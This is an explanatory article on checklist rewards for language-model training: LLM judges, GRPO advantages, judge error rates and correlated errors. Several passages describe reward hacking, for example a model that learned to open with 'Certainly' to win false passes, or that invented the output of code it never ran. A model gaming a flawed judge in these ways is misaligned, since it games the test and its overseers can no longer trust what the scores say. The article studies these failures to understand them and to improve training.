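# Averaging LLM judgments over a checklist, and the cost of partial credit

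## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores rather than on texts to imitate. The model writes several responses to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to produce whatever earns reward, which may not be what its designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

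The most dependable rewards come from rule-based checkers, programs that test a requirement exactly. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in coding, it can run the generated code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a simple rule: 1 if the answer matches the reference, −1 if it does not. To fit this rule, *DAPO* had to rewrite its problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c became one that asked for a + b + c.

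Few tasks can be checked entirely by a program. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that a model trained only on instructions with checkable answers can learn exact correctness and adherence to a format, but not qualities such as staying on topic or writing in a suitable style. Assessing those qualities requires reading the response. People are too slow to read every response in a training run, so a second language model, called the judge, does it. Unlike a program that can only match strings, the judge can assess meaning, but it also makes mistakes, and the tasks that need it most have no exact checker to catch them.

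### One prompt, three rewards

Take an example from Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a paper from the AI company Cohere: "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris; do not use the word travel." Before training starts, a language model turns the prompt into a checklist of items, each a requirement phrased as a yes/no question. In the Cohere experiments DeepSeek R1 wrote the checklists, under orders to cover everything a correct response needs and to leave out anything inessential. Most of its checklists had between five and eight items, and they stayed fixed throughout training. For the Paris prompt three are enough:

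1. Does the response have exactly three bullet points?
2. Is every bullet point about Paris?
3. Does the response avoid the word "travel"?

A program could settle items 1 and 3 by counting bullets and searching for a string, but item 2 needs a reader. Dash and colleagues list ways a checklist can go wrong at this stage, including an item nobody asked for ("Is the response engaging?") and an item that combines two requirements, so that a "no" doesn't show which one failed.

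Suppose the model responds with one bullet on the Louvre, one on the Eiffel Tower, and one saying that the Métro makes travel across the city cheap. The judge receives one checklist item at a time, along with the instruction and the response, and must answer only yes or no. If it makes no mistakes, its verdicts are yes, yes, no.

The average reward is the share of checklist items judged met, here 2/3. This is partial credit, a reward above zero for a response that leaves a requirement unmet. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every item is judged met and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. For a holistic verdict, the judge reads the whole response once, without the checklist, and decides whether it satisfies the instruction. The correct holistic verdict here is no, for a reward of 0, but a judge could easily miss one word in three tidy bullets about Paris and answer yes, for a reward of 1.

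The same mistake can also affect the other two rules. A false pass, meaning a yes on an item that the response does not meet, would raise the average from 2/3 to 1 and the all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1. But the rules differ even when the judge is perfect. The all-or-nothing reward and the holistic verdict are both meant to measure strict success, which means that a response meets every item, while the average is meant to measure the share of items met. These two targets differ whenever a response meets some but not all of the items.

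Partial credit lets a reward distinguish a mediocre response from a bad one. In Cohere's plain-language summary of their paper, Dash, Clavier and colleagues imagine a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors and reasons, ending in "Happy reading!" One response does everything except name the authors. Another just says that it prefers science fiction. With five checklist items, the average gives them 0.8 and 0, while an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0, even though the first nearly meets the request. But the average counts every item equally, and a user who wanted the authors may find the first response about as useless as the second.

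### Weights, and things to avoid

The usual remedy for unequal importance is to weight the items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as

```
R = (w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wK·vK) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wK)
```

where vk is 1 if the judge says yes to item k and 0 if it says no, and wk is that item's weight. With equal weights this is the plain share of items judged met. With only one item, tested by a program, it is the ordinary reward of RLVR. Gunjal and colleagues gave an item they labelled essential a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Common pitfalls got 0.8.

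Some checklists give negative weights to things a response should avoid. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same sum in the numerator but divides by the sum of the positive weights only. A perfect response still scores 1, but a bad one can score below zero. For the Paris prompt, item 3 would become "Does the response use the word travel?" with a weight of −1. The Métro response would then score (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1/2, instead of the 2/3 it got with the positive phrasing.

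So the wording of an item changes the score. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, rescales its scores partly for this reason, since rewriting positive items as negative ones would lower the raw averages even if the responses were no worse. Gunjal and colleagues phrased their pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), which keeps scores between 0 and 1. But the choice matters much less in training than one would expect from these numbers, because the algorithm most of this work uses only compares rewards with one another.

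### From reward to update

That algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO typically trains a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Groups vary in size: DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16, Dash and colleagues 8. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage of each response:

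```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread
```

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. When the reward is given only at the end of the response, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it has the same advantage.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the Paris prompt. Response B is the one about the Métro.

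| Response | Exactly three bullets? | About Paris? | Avoids "travel"? | Average reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | no | yes | no | 1/3 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average rewards have a mean of 2/3 and a spread of about 0.24. B's reward equals the mean, so the update doesn't change B's probability. Under the all-or-nothing rule the mean is 1/4, and the update makes B less likely, along with C and D. Both rules give B and C the same reward, although they fail different items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of adding up points.

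Adding a constant to every reward in the group has no effect, because the mean rises by the same amount, leaving the spread and each reward's difference from the mean unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also cancels out, because it scales the differences and the spread equally. This second cancellation is slightly inexact when an implementation adds a tiny number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, as many do; *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds 0.0001. DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 therefore train the model in essentially the same way as 1 and 0 would.

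This is also why it hardly matters whether item 3 is phrased negatively or positively. If R is the reward with the negative item, the reward with the positive one is (2R + 1)/3. This only scales and shifts R, so the advantages are the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) builds this into its formula by treating the negative items as a fixed offset, which it subtracts from the weighted sum before dividing. The equivalence assumes that the judge gives opposite answers to "does it use the word?" and "does it avoid the word?", which a program would do but a language model might not.

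If the judge said yes to item 3 for every response, that item would add a constant 1/3 to every reward. The model would then learn nothing about avoiding the word, even though the rewards would look fine.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, whether the responses were all perfect or all hopeless. DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, and one run with this filter discarded 60.7% of the groups because their responses were all right or all wrong.

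The average and the all-or-nothing rule differ most when the all-or-nothing rule gives every response the same reward. Suppose response A in the table is replaced with a second copy of D, so that no response in the group is a strict success. The all-or-nothing rewards are now 0, 0, 0, 0, and the model learns nothing from them. The average rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6, so B and C get an advantage of +1 and the two copies of D get −1. The model can now learn that B is better than D, which is true. But because every token in B gets the same advantage, the update also makes the word "travel" more probable.

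B is the same response that the update left alone in the previous example, and only the other responses in its group have changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the GRPO advantage as depending entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. Because the advantage is also divided by the spread of the rewards, two perfect responses and two worthless ones, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, would get the same +1, +1, −1, −1. A reward of 2/3 in this group is therefore encouraged as strongly as a full success would be in that one.

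### Where checklist rewards came from

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the AI company Anthropic in which a fixed list of written principles guided an AI's feedback on every prompt. Checklists tailored to individual prompts came a little later and were first used to evaluate models or to improve their answers at the time of use. Viswanathan and colleagues trained on such checklists with a method they named Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, and they believed they were the first to train this way.

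Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions, gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100, and sampled two responses per instruction. A judge scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and they took the mean. Where a program could test an item exactly, they averaged in its result too. They treated the response with the higher weighted average across items as the better one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO, so it learned from which response was preferred instead of from a numerical reward. They report that this was the only method they compared that improved the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all five of their benchmarks.

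Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is yes, which is the all-or-nothing standard. But they rank responses by a weighted average, so a response that fails an item can still win its pair and go into training as the preferred one. Later work took up this tension.

Rubrics as Rewards, also from 2025, brought checklists to GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. On 1,000 medical test questions, their best variant scored 28% higher, in relative terms, than training on a plain 1-to-10 rating. However, that variant showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for one score instead of adding up verdicts. The approach spread quickly. Shan and Shao list nineteen methods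 in their table, with GRPO the most common training algorithm, and in 2026 Yazdani and colleagues still described adding up the points for satisfied items as a common approach.

Much of this work asked what should go on the checklist, but Dash and colleagues asked what happens when the checklist is fine and the judge is unreliable. Their method, Soft-RLVR, uses the plain average, which they treat as a relaxation of the goal of strict success. Averaging can cancel out some of the judge's errors, provided the errors on different items are not strongly correlated, but it also rewards incomplete responses. They prove conditions under which the benefit of canceling errors outweighs the harm of rewarding incomplete responses.

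To test the idea, they needed to know when the judge was wrong, so they trained on 56,339 prompts whose explicit constraints a program can check, but did not use the program's checks in the reward. The score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with the same kinds of constraints, rose by up to 11.1 points. This setup makes the judge's errors measurable, which is rare in this literature, but it also means the evidence comes from tasks that a program could have scored without a judge.

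## How often judges err on a single requirement, and what random error does to training

A judge errs on a checklist item when it fails a response that meets the item or passes one that doesn't (a false pass). Sensitivity is the share of met items that the judge marks as met. Specificity is the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet, so the false-pass rate is 1 minus specificity.

Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let the truth be 1 for a met item and 0 for an unmet one. On met items the verdicts then average out at the sensitivity, and on unmet items at 1 minus the specificity. One formula gives both:

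```
expected verdict = (1 − specificity) + alpha × truth
alpha = sensitivity + specificity − 1
```

Alpha is the rate at which the judge says yes to met items minus the rate at which it says yes to unmet ones. A perfect judge has an alpha of 1. A judge that tosses a coin has an alpha of 0, and so does one that says yes to everything, because both say yes to met and unmet items equally often. A negative alpha means the judge says yes more often to unmet items than to met ones. Statisticians call alpha Youden's index.

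Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this formula for verdicts on whole answers. They explicitly assume that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, but concede that real judges violate this assumption, since certain phrases in a response can make a false pass more likely.

### Random and systematic error

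Two judges with the same specificity can make very different mistakes. At a specificity of 0.7, a judge wrongly passes 30% of unmet items. If it has a 30% chance of passing each unmet item every time it is asked, its errors are random, and taking the majority of three answers cuts the false-pass rate to about 22%. The majority of nine cuts it to about 10%. If the judge instead passes the same 30% of unmet items every time, its errors are systematic, and the false-pass rate stays at 30% however many answers are combined.

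*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an error is random only if, once the correctness of the response is known, nothing else about the prompt or the response helps to predict it. A judge that wrongly accepts 70% of the bad responses that open with "Certainly" will sometimes change its answer when asked again, but its errors still follow a pattern. A model in training can learn that pattern, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. Asking twice is therefore a useful test for random error, but it can miss patterns like this one.

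### Measured error rates

To measure these rates, Dash and colleagues had two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, judge the same responses from their starting model. They compared the verdicts with IFEval's exact checks. For the item-level rates, they used the IFEval constraints themselves as the checklist, so a badly written item could not count against the judge.

| Judge | Verdict on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alpha |
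|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | single items | 0.873 | 0.717 | 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | whole response | 0.477 | 0.662 | 0.139 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | single items | 0.860 | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | whole response | 0.552 | 0.709 | 0.261 |

On single items, GPT-OSS-20B recognises 87% of the met constraints but wrongly marks 28% of the unmet ones as met. The larger judge does no better. On whole responses, GPT-OSS-20B rejects more than half of those that pass every exact check.

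Some of those rejections may not be errors. The exact checks cover features such as the number of list items or a closing phrase, whereas a holistic judge also reads the content. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user requests two science fiction books and the response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. The response passes the exact checks because it has two list items and the right closing words. A holistic judge may still classify the books as political fiction and reject the response, which the comparison counts as a wrong rejection. The sensitivity of 0.477 therefore measures agreement with a narrower standard than the judge applied, and the contrast with 0.873 overstates how much worse holistic judging is.

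Medical and scientific checklists have no exact checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026) instead used the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The candidate judges assessed responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: false passes | Medical: wrong rejections | Science: false passes | Science: wrong rejections |
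|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B shouldn't be compared directly with Cohere's 28%. Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but in every row the two error figures and the agreement add up to 100%, within rounding, so they are most likely shares of all verdicts. Cohere's 28% is a share of unmet items only. If half the medical items were unmet, Qwen3-30B-A3B would be wrongly passing 74% of them, and GPT-5 about 9%. Whatever the real proportion of unmet items, the share of them wrongly passed can't be lower than the false-positive figure in the table.

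The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against human graders on macro-F1, a measure that gives yes and no verdicts equal importance. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is within the range of agreement between human experts. But when a judge makes the same mistake as the panel, it counts as a correct verdict, and shared mistakes seem to be common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier error, cites a finding that nine frontier judges together provided about as much independent information as two.

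In both sets of measurements, judges err towards yes more often than towards no. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency in mathematics. On the benchmark MATH-500, one language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, whereas a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. One reward model they cite erred the other way, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Error rates are much higher on difficult items. Across 18 judges, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% on the harder half of a set of disputed checklist items, which corresponds to an alpha between 0.11 and 0.70.

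### Why random error mostly slows training

If every item has the same error rates, the formula for one verdict carries over to the average reward:

```
expected average reward = (1 − specificity) + alpha × true share of items met
```

The first term is the same for every response, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true difference between responses, multiplied by alpha. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact as long as the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the spread adds a further factor.

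The simplest case is symmetric noise, in which each verdict flips with the same probability p whether the item is met or not. Alpha is then 1 − 2p. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the expected differences between responses shrink to 80% of their true size. With 30% flipped, they shrink to 40%. They reverse only when more than half the verdicts are wrong.

A single comparison can still be wrong. Responses B and D to the Paris prompt truly meet 2/3 and 1/3 of the items, and with GPT-OSS-20B's item-level rates, their expected rewards are 0.68 and 0.48. If the errors are independent, one round of judging puts B ahead 56% of the time, ties them 32% and puts D ahead 12%. But training uses many rounds. Dash and colleagues made 500 updates with a batch size of 256. Over that many comparisons, random errors largely cancel, while the real advantage of meeting one more item remains.

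In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theory of training with right-or-wrong verdicts. In their model, wrong answers die out if alpha is positive, and noise mainly changes how long learning takes. If alpha is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

Correcting rewards for a judge's known error rates has no effect in GRPO if the correction is applied before the advantages are computed. Cai and colleagues show that subtracting the false-pass rate from the reward and dividing by alpha, which is one minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates, gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward. But GRPO compares rewards within a group, which cancels any such shift and rescaling, so they had to build the correction into the advantages themselves.

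### Tests with injected errors

To test how much noise training can tolerate, researchers usually flip some of an exact checker's verdicts, train on the altered verdicts, and evaluate the model with the unaltered checker. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of their mathematics questions, which leaves an alpha of 0.2. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 50% of the questions, which makes alpha zero, the model didn't learn.

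Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried a setup closer to a checklist. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. With up to 20% noise, the score late in training on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40% noise on, the score dropped substantially.

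However, the encouraging figure of 20% comes from runs in which an error flipped every test result for every response to a prompt at once, the kind of noise that least resembles a checklist judge's. Such a flip exactly reverses the group's advantages, so the average update keeps its direction. A judge that occasionally errs on single items instead scrambles the order of responses within the group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each test result independently with a probability of 10%, the best score was 85.4, compared with 90.0 for clean training and 89.1 for whole-group flips at the same rate. They had just two runs with independent flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

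Other limits appear in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although an alpha of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.
- In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips cost anywhere from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of this may come from their set-up, which left out the usual cap on the size of each update; restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.
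- False passes cost more than wrong rejections even when alpha is the same. At an alpha of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' coding model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, against 20.8 with a clean checker.

Longer training doesn't always make up for noise in the judgments. Many set-ups penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it started.

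Some of the evidence that training tolerates random error is also open to doubt. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a model, 44 use Qwen. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Random rewards have an alpha of zero, so a model should learn nothing from them. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gain, but some suspect the model had already seen the benchmark. Part of a Qwen model's improvement under noisy rewards may therefore come from something other than the rewards. This is less of a concern for Lv and colleagues' result, because their model failed to learn at 50% noise.

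### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Random flips of the checker's verdicts and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

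Systematic false passes did more damage. In one run, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but it had little to learn from because nearly every response earned full reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote code that it had no means of running and made up the output, instead of just adding the word to a normal answer.

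The effect of rewarding a trigger phrase depends on what else is in the responses that contain it. Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages, under the true checker, of responses containing a given phrase. Rewarding the phrase made the model worse when this average was negative and the phrase was common at the start of training. When the average was positive, the model usually plateaued.

Alpha doesn't measure any of this. The checker that rejected English had an alpha close to zero at the start, yet the model learned. Other checkers had very few false passes at the start, but training on them collapsed. In another comparison, a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. These experiments used hand-made errors on a simple task with one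 verdict per response. Egashira and colleagues name checklist rewards among the settings still to be tested.

### Training with real judges

A real judge makes both kinds of error at once. In the coding study, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted each test's result. Training with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge peaked at 87.1, close to the 90.0 reached with clean rewards. With Qwen3-4B it peaked at 70.4, early in the run, and then declined while the reward from the judge rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was less reliable when it predicted a pass. The study ran each judge only once and doesn't show which errors harmed training. Qwen3-30B-A3B did well here despite being the most lenient judge in Scale AI's table, so a judge's error rate on one task may be a poor guide to its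 error rate on another.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of judges on actual checklists in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 judges and selected 12 for training Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks from HealthBench and PRBench. Three frontier models then scored the trained models, and also provided the reference verdicts for measuring the judges' accuracy. They measured accuracy by F1, which is high only if most of a judge's yes verdicts are right and it finds most of the met items.

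Judges that agreed more with the frontier models didn't reliably train better models. On the full HealthBench test set, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The model trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open-weight judge, scored 0.45. On the hard subset, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma gave one of the best results and training with Qwen3 8B left the model below its starting point. Qwen3 8B was judging a copy of itself, which may have made its errors easier to exploit, though Plesner and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

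Always using Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored an average of 1 point lower than using the best judge in each setting. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with it costs $0.45, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Using the cheapest acceptable judge scored 2.7 points lower on average, and 6.2 lower on the full HealthBench set. "Good enough" here means close to the best of the judges used in training. No frontier reference model was used in training, so it is unknown how much scores would have improved with more accurate verdicts. Gemma was also picked after the results were known, and there were no controlled repeats to separate the judge's effect from chance.

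Judges seem to need a minimum accuracy for training to help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Dash and colleagues saw no gain when they used their untrained starting model to judge a separate model during training.

Above the floor, further accuracy seems to improve training only slightly. When Dash and colleagues used the true constraints as the checklist, training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge raised the IFEval score from 73.89 to 85.90 in 200 steps, while training with the exact checker raised it to 87.20. The judge passed 28% of unmet items at the start, but training with it still achieved about 90% of the exact checker's gain and finished 1.3 points lower. In a separate experiment where the model judged its own responses, increasing the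 votes per item from three to eight added 0.75 points. Gupta and Joshi report that a mathematics checker far more accurate than the standard one improved training by only 0.8 points.

Training already averages over thousands of responses, so the random error that a checklist removes may have done little harm. This weakens one argument for checklists, that averaging across items can make a reward less noisy. Systematic error is more serious, and neither kind of averaging removes it. If a judge always overlooks "travel" in the last bullet, it will do so in every group and on every vote, and the model can learn to put the word there.

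## When averaging verdicts reduces noise and when it does not

Training can average verdicts over repeated answers to one item, over the items on a checklist, or over several judges. Averaging one judge's repeated answers to the same item reduces only the part of its error that changes from one answer to the next. Averaging over items also reduces the effect of mistakes that the judge would repeat every time, provided it makes them on some items and not on others. Averaging over judges reduces the effect of mistakes that only one of them makes. None of these methods removes a mistake shared by all the verdicts being averaged.

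### Asking about one item several times

Suppose that, for a given response and item, the judge says yes with probability μ. A single verdict, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, has a variance of μ(1 − μ). Averaging J independent verdicts reduces the variance to μ(1 − μ)/J, but the expected value is still μ, whether or not the response meets the item. Taking the majority makes the judge's more likely answer even more likely, which helps only if the judge gets the item right more than half the time. If the judge passes an unmet item 60% of the time, a majority of nine verdicts passes it 73% of the time.

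The value of repeated votes depends on how much of a judge's error is random. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several language models with human raters on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. As a spot check, they ran one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, twice on 82 pairs with graded scales, and its verdict changed on 11 of them (13%). It missed the human label on 28% to 86% of pairs, depending on the graded dataset, so most of its errors must recur when it is asked again. Some of these errors may be the raters' rather than the judge's, because the human labels are averages that often fall between two levels.

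Dash and colleagues got a small gain from raising the votes per item from three to eight, but it may not come from less noise alone, because the change also relaxed the pass mark. Their self-judging model counted an item as met when at least 75% of its votes were yes, which requires all three votes out of three but only six out of eight.

### Averaging over the items on a checklist

The case for checklists as a way to reduce noise rests on a short derivation. The variance μ(1 − μ) of one verdict is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If the errors on K items are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the sum of the verdicts by K divides its variance by K²:

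```
variance of the average = (1/K²) × (sum of the K variances)
                        ≤ (1/K²) × (K/4) = 1/(4K)
```

Dash and colleagues prove this bound and use it to argue that a checklist gives a steadier reward than a holistic verdict. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the reward, can reach 0.5 for one verdict but is at most 0.29 for three items and 0.18 for eight.

They call the independence assumption idealised and note that positive correlation shrinks the gain. The size of the loss follows from a standard formula. Let every verdict have variance v and let the errors on any two items have correlation rho. Each pair of items now adds 2 × rho × v to the variance of the sum, and there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

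```
variance of the average = v × (1 + (K − 1) × rho) / K
effective number of items = K / (1 + (K − 1) × rho)
```

The second line gives the number of independent items that would have the same variance. As K grows, this number approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it.

| Items | rho = 0 | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.2 | rho = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
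| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a checklist of 20 items is barely steadier than one of three.

A judge's errors on different items can be correlated for several reasons. Items may overlap. If one asks whether every bullet is about Paris and another asks whether every bullet names a sight in Paris, a judge that believes Versailles is in the city will get both wrong for the same reason. If the judge answers all the items in one call, it reads its early verdicts before giving later ones, and a good first impression may carry over. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters for a century. Judges may also favour a response for a quality unrelated to the items, such as its length. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages, and ten of them favoured the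 longer of two responses more often than people did.

Dash and colleagues ran their judge with a separate call for each item, which prevents only some of the correlation between errors. For a fixed response, the verdicts are independent because nothing passes from one call to the next. But their proof also assumes that the error rates are the same for all responses. If polished prose raises the chance of a false pass on every item, polished responses will tend to collect more false passes than plain ones, and the errors will be correlated across responses even though each call was separate.

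Some correlation is harmless in GRPO, because if the judge makes the same mistake on an item for every response in the group, subtracting the group mean removes it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though part of that correlation may just reflect how hard the prompt was. That figure doesn't belong in the formula above. Correlation between the judge's errors on different items for one response is the harmful kind, because it raises or lowers that response's score relative to the others in its group.

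Direct measurements of that correlation for yes/no checklists are hard to find. The nearest figure comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, which reports how strongly a judge's scores on different traits of an essay remain correlated after statistical calibration. The mean over judges was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. If errors on checklist items were correlated to the same degree, eight items would count as 2.8 independent ones at the mean correlation, and between 1.8 and 3.9 depending on the judge. But according to the audit, such values depend heavily on the calibration. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another. Trait scores are also graded rather than yes or no, so 0.264 is at best a plausible order of magnitude for checklists.

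The evidence on joint and separate grading is about accuracy, not whether a judge's errors are correlated across criteria. Mikhailov and colleagues had judges compare pairs of responses on five criteria, either all in one call or one call per criterion. Splitting the criteria made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts, but it lowered every judge's agreement with people when the judges also had to write out their reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether the judges read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, although separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges. Neither result rules out a halo, because a judge can be equally accurate in both modes but bunch its mistakes on the same responses in one of them, which would make the average noisier.

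### Panels of judges

Correlation between judges is much better documented, and the same formula applies with judges in place of items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

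More accurate judges don't necessarily help, because their remaining errors may be ones they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge had to pick the better response in each pair.

| Panel | Judges | Mean accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Counts as | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
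| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

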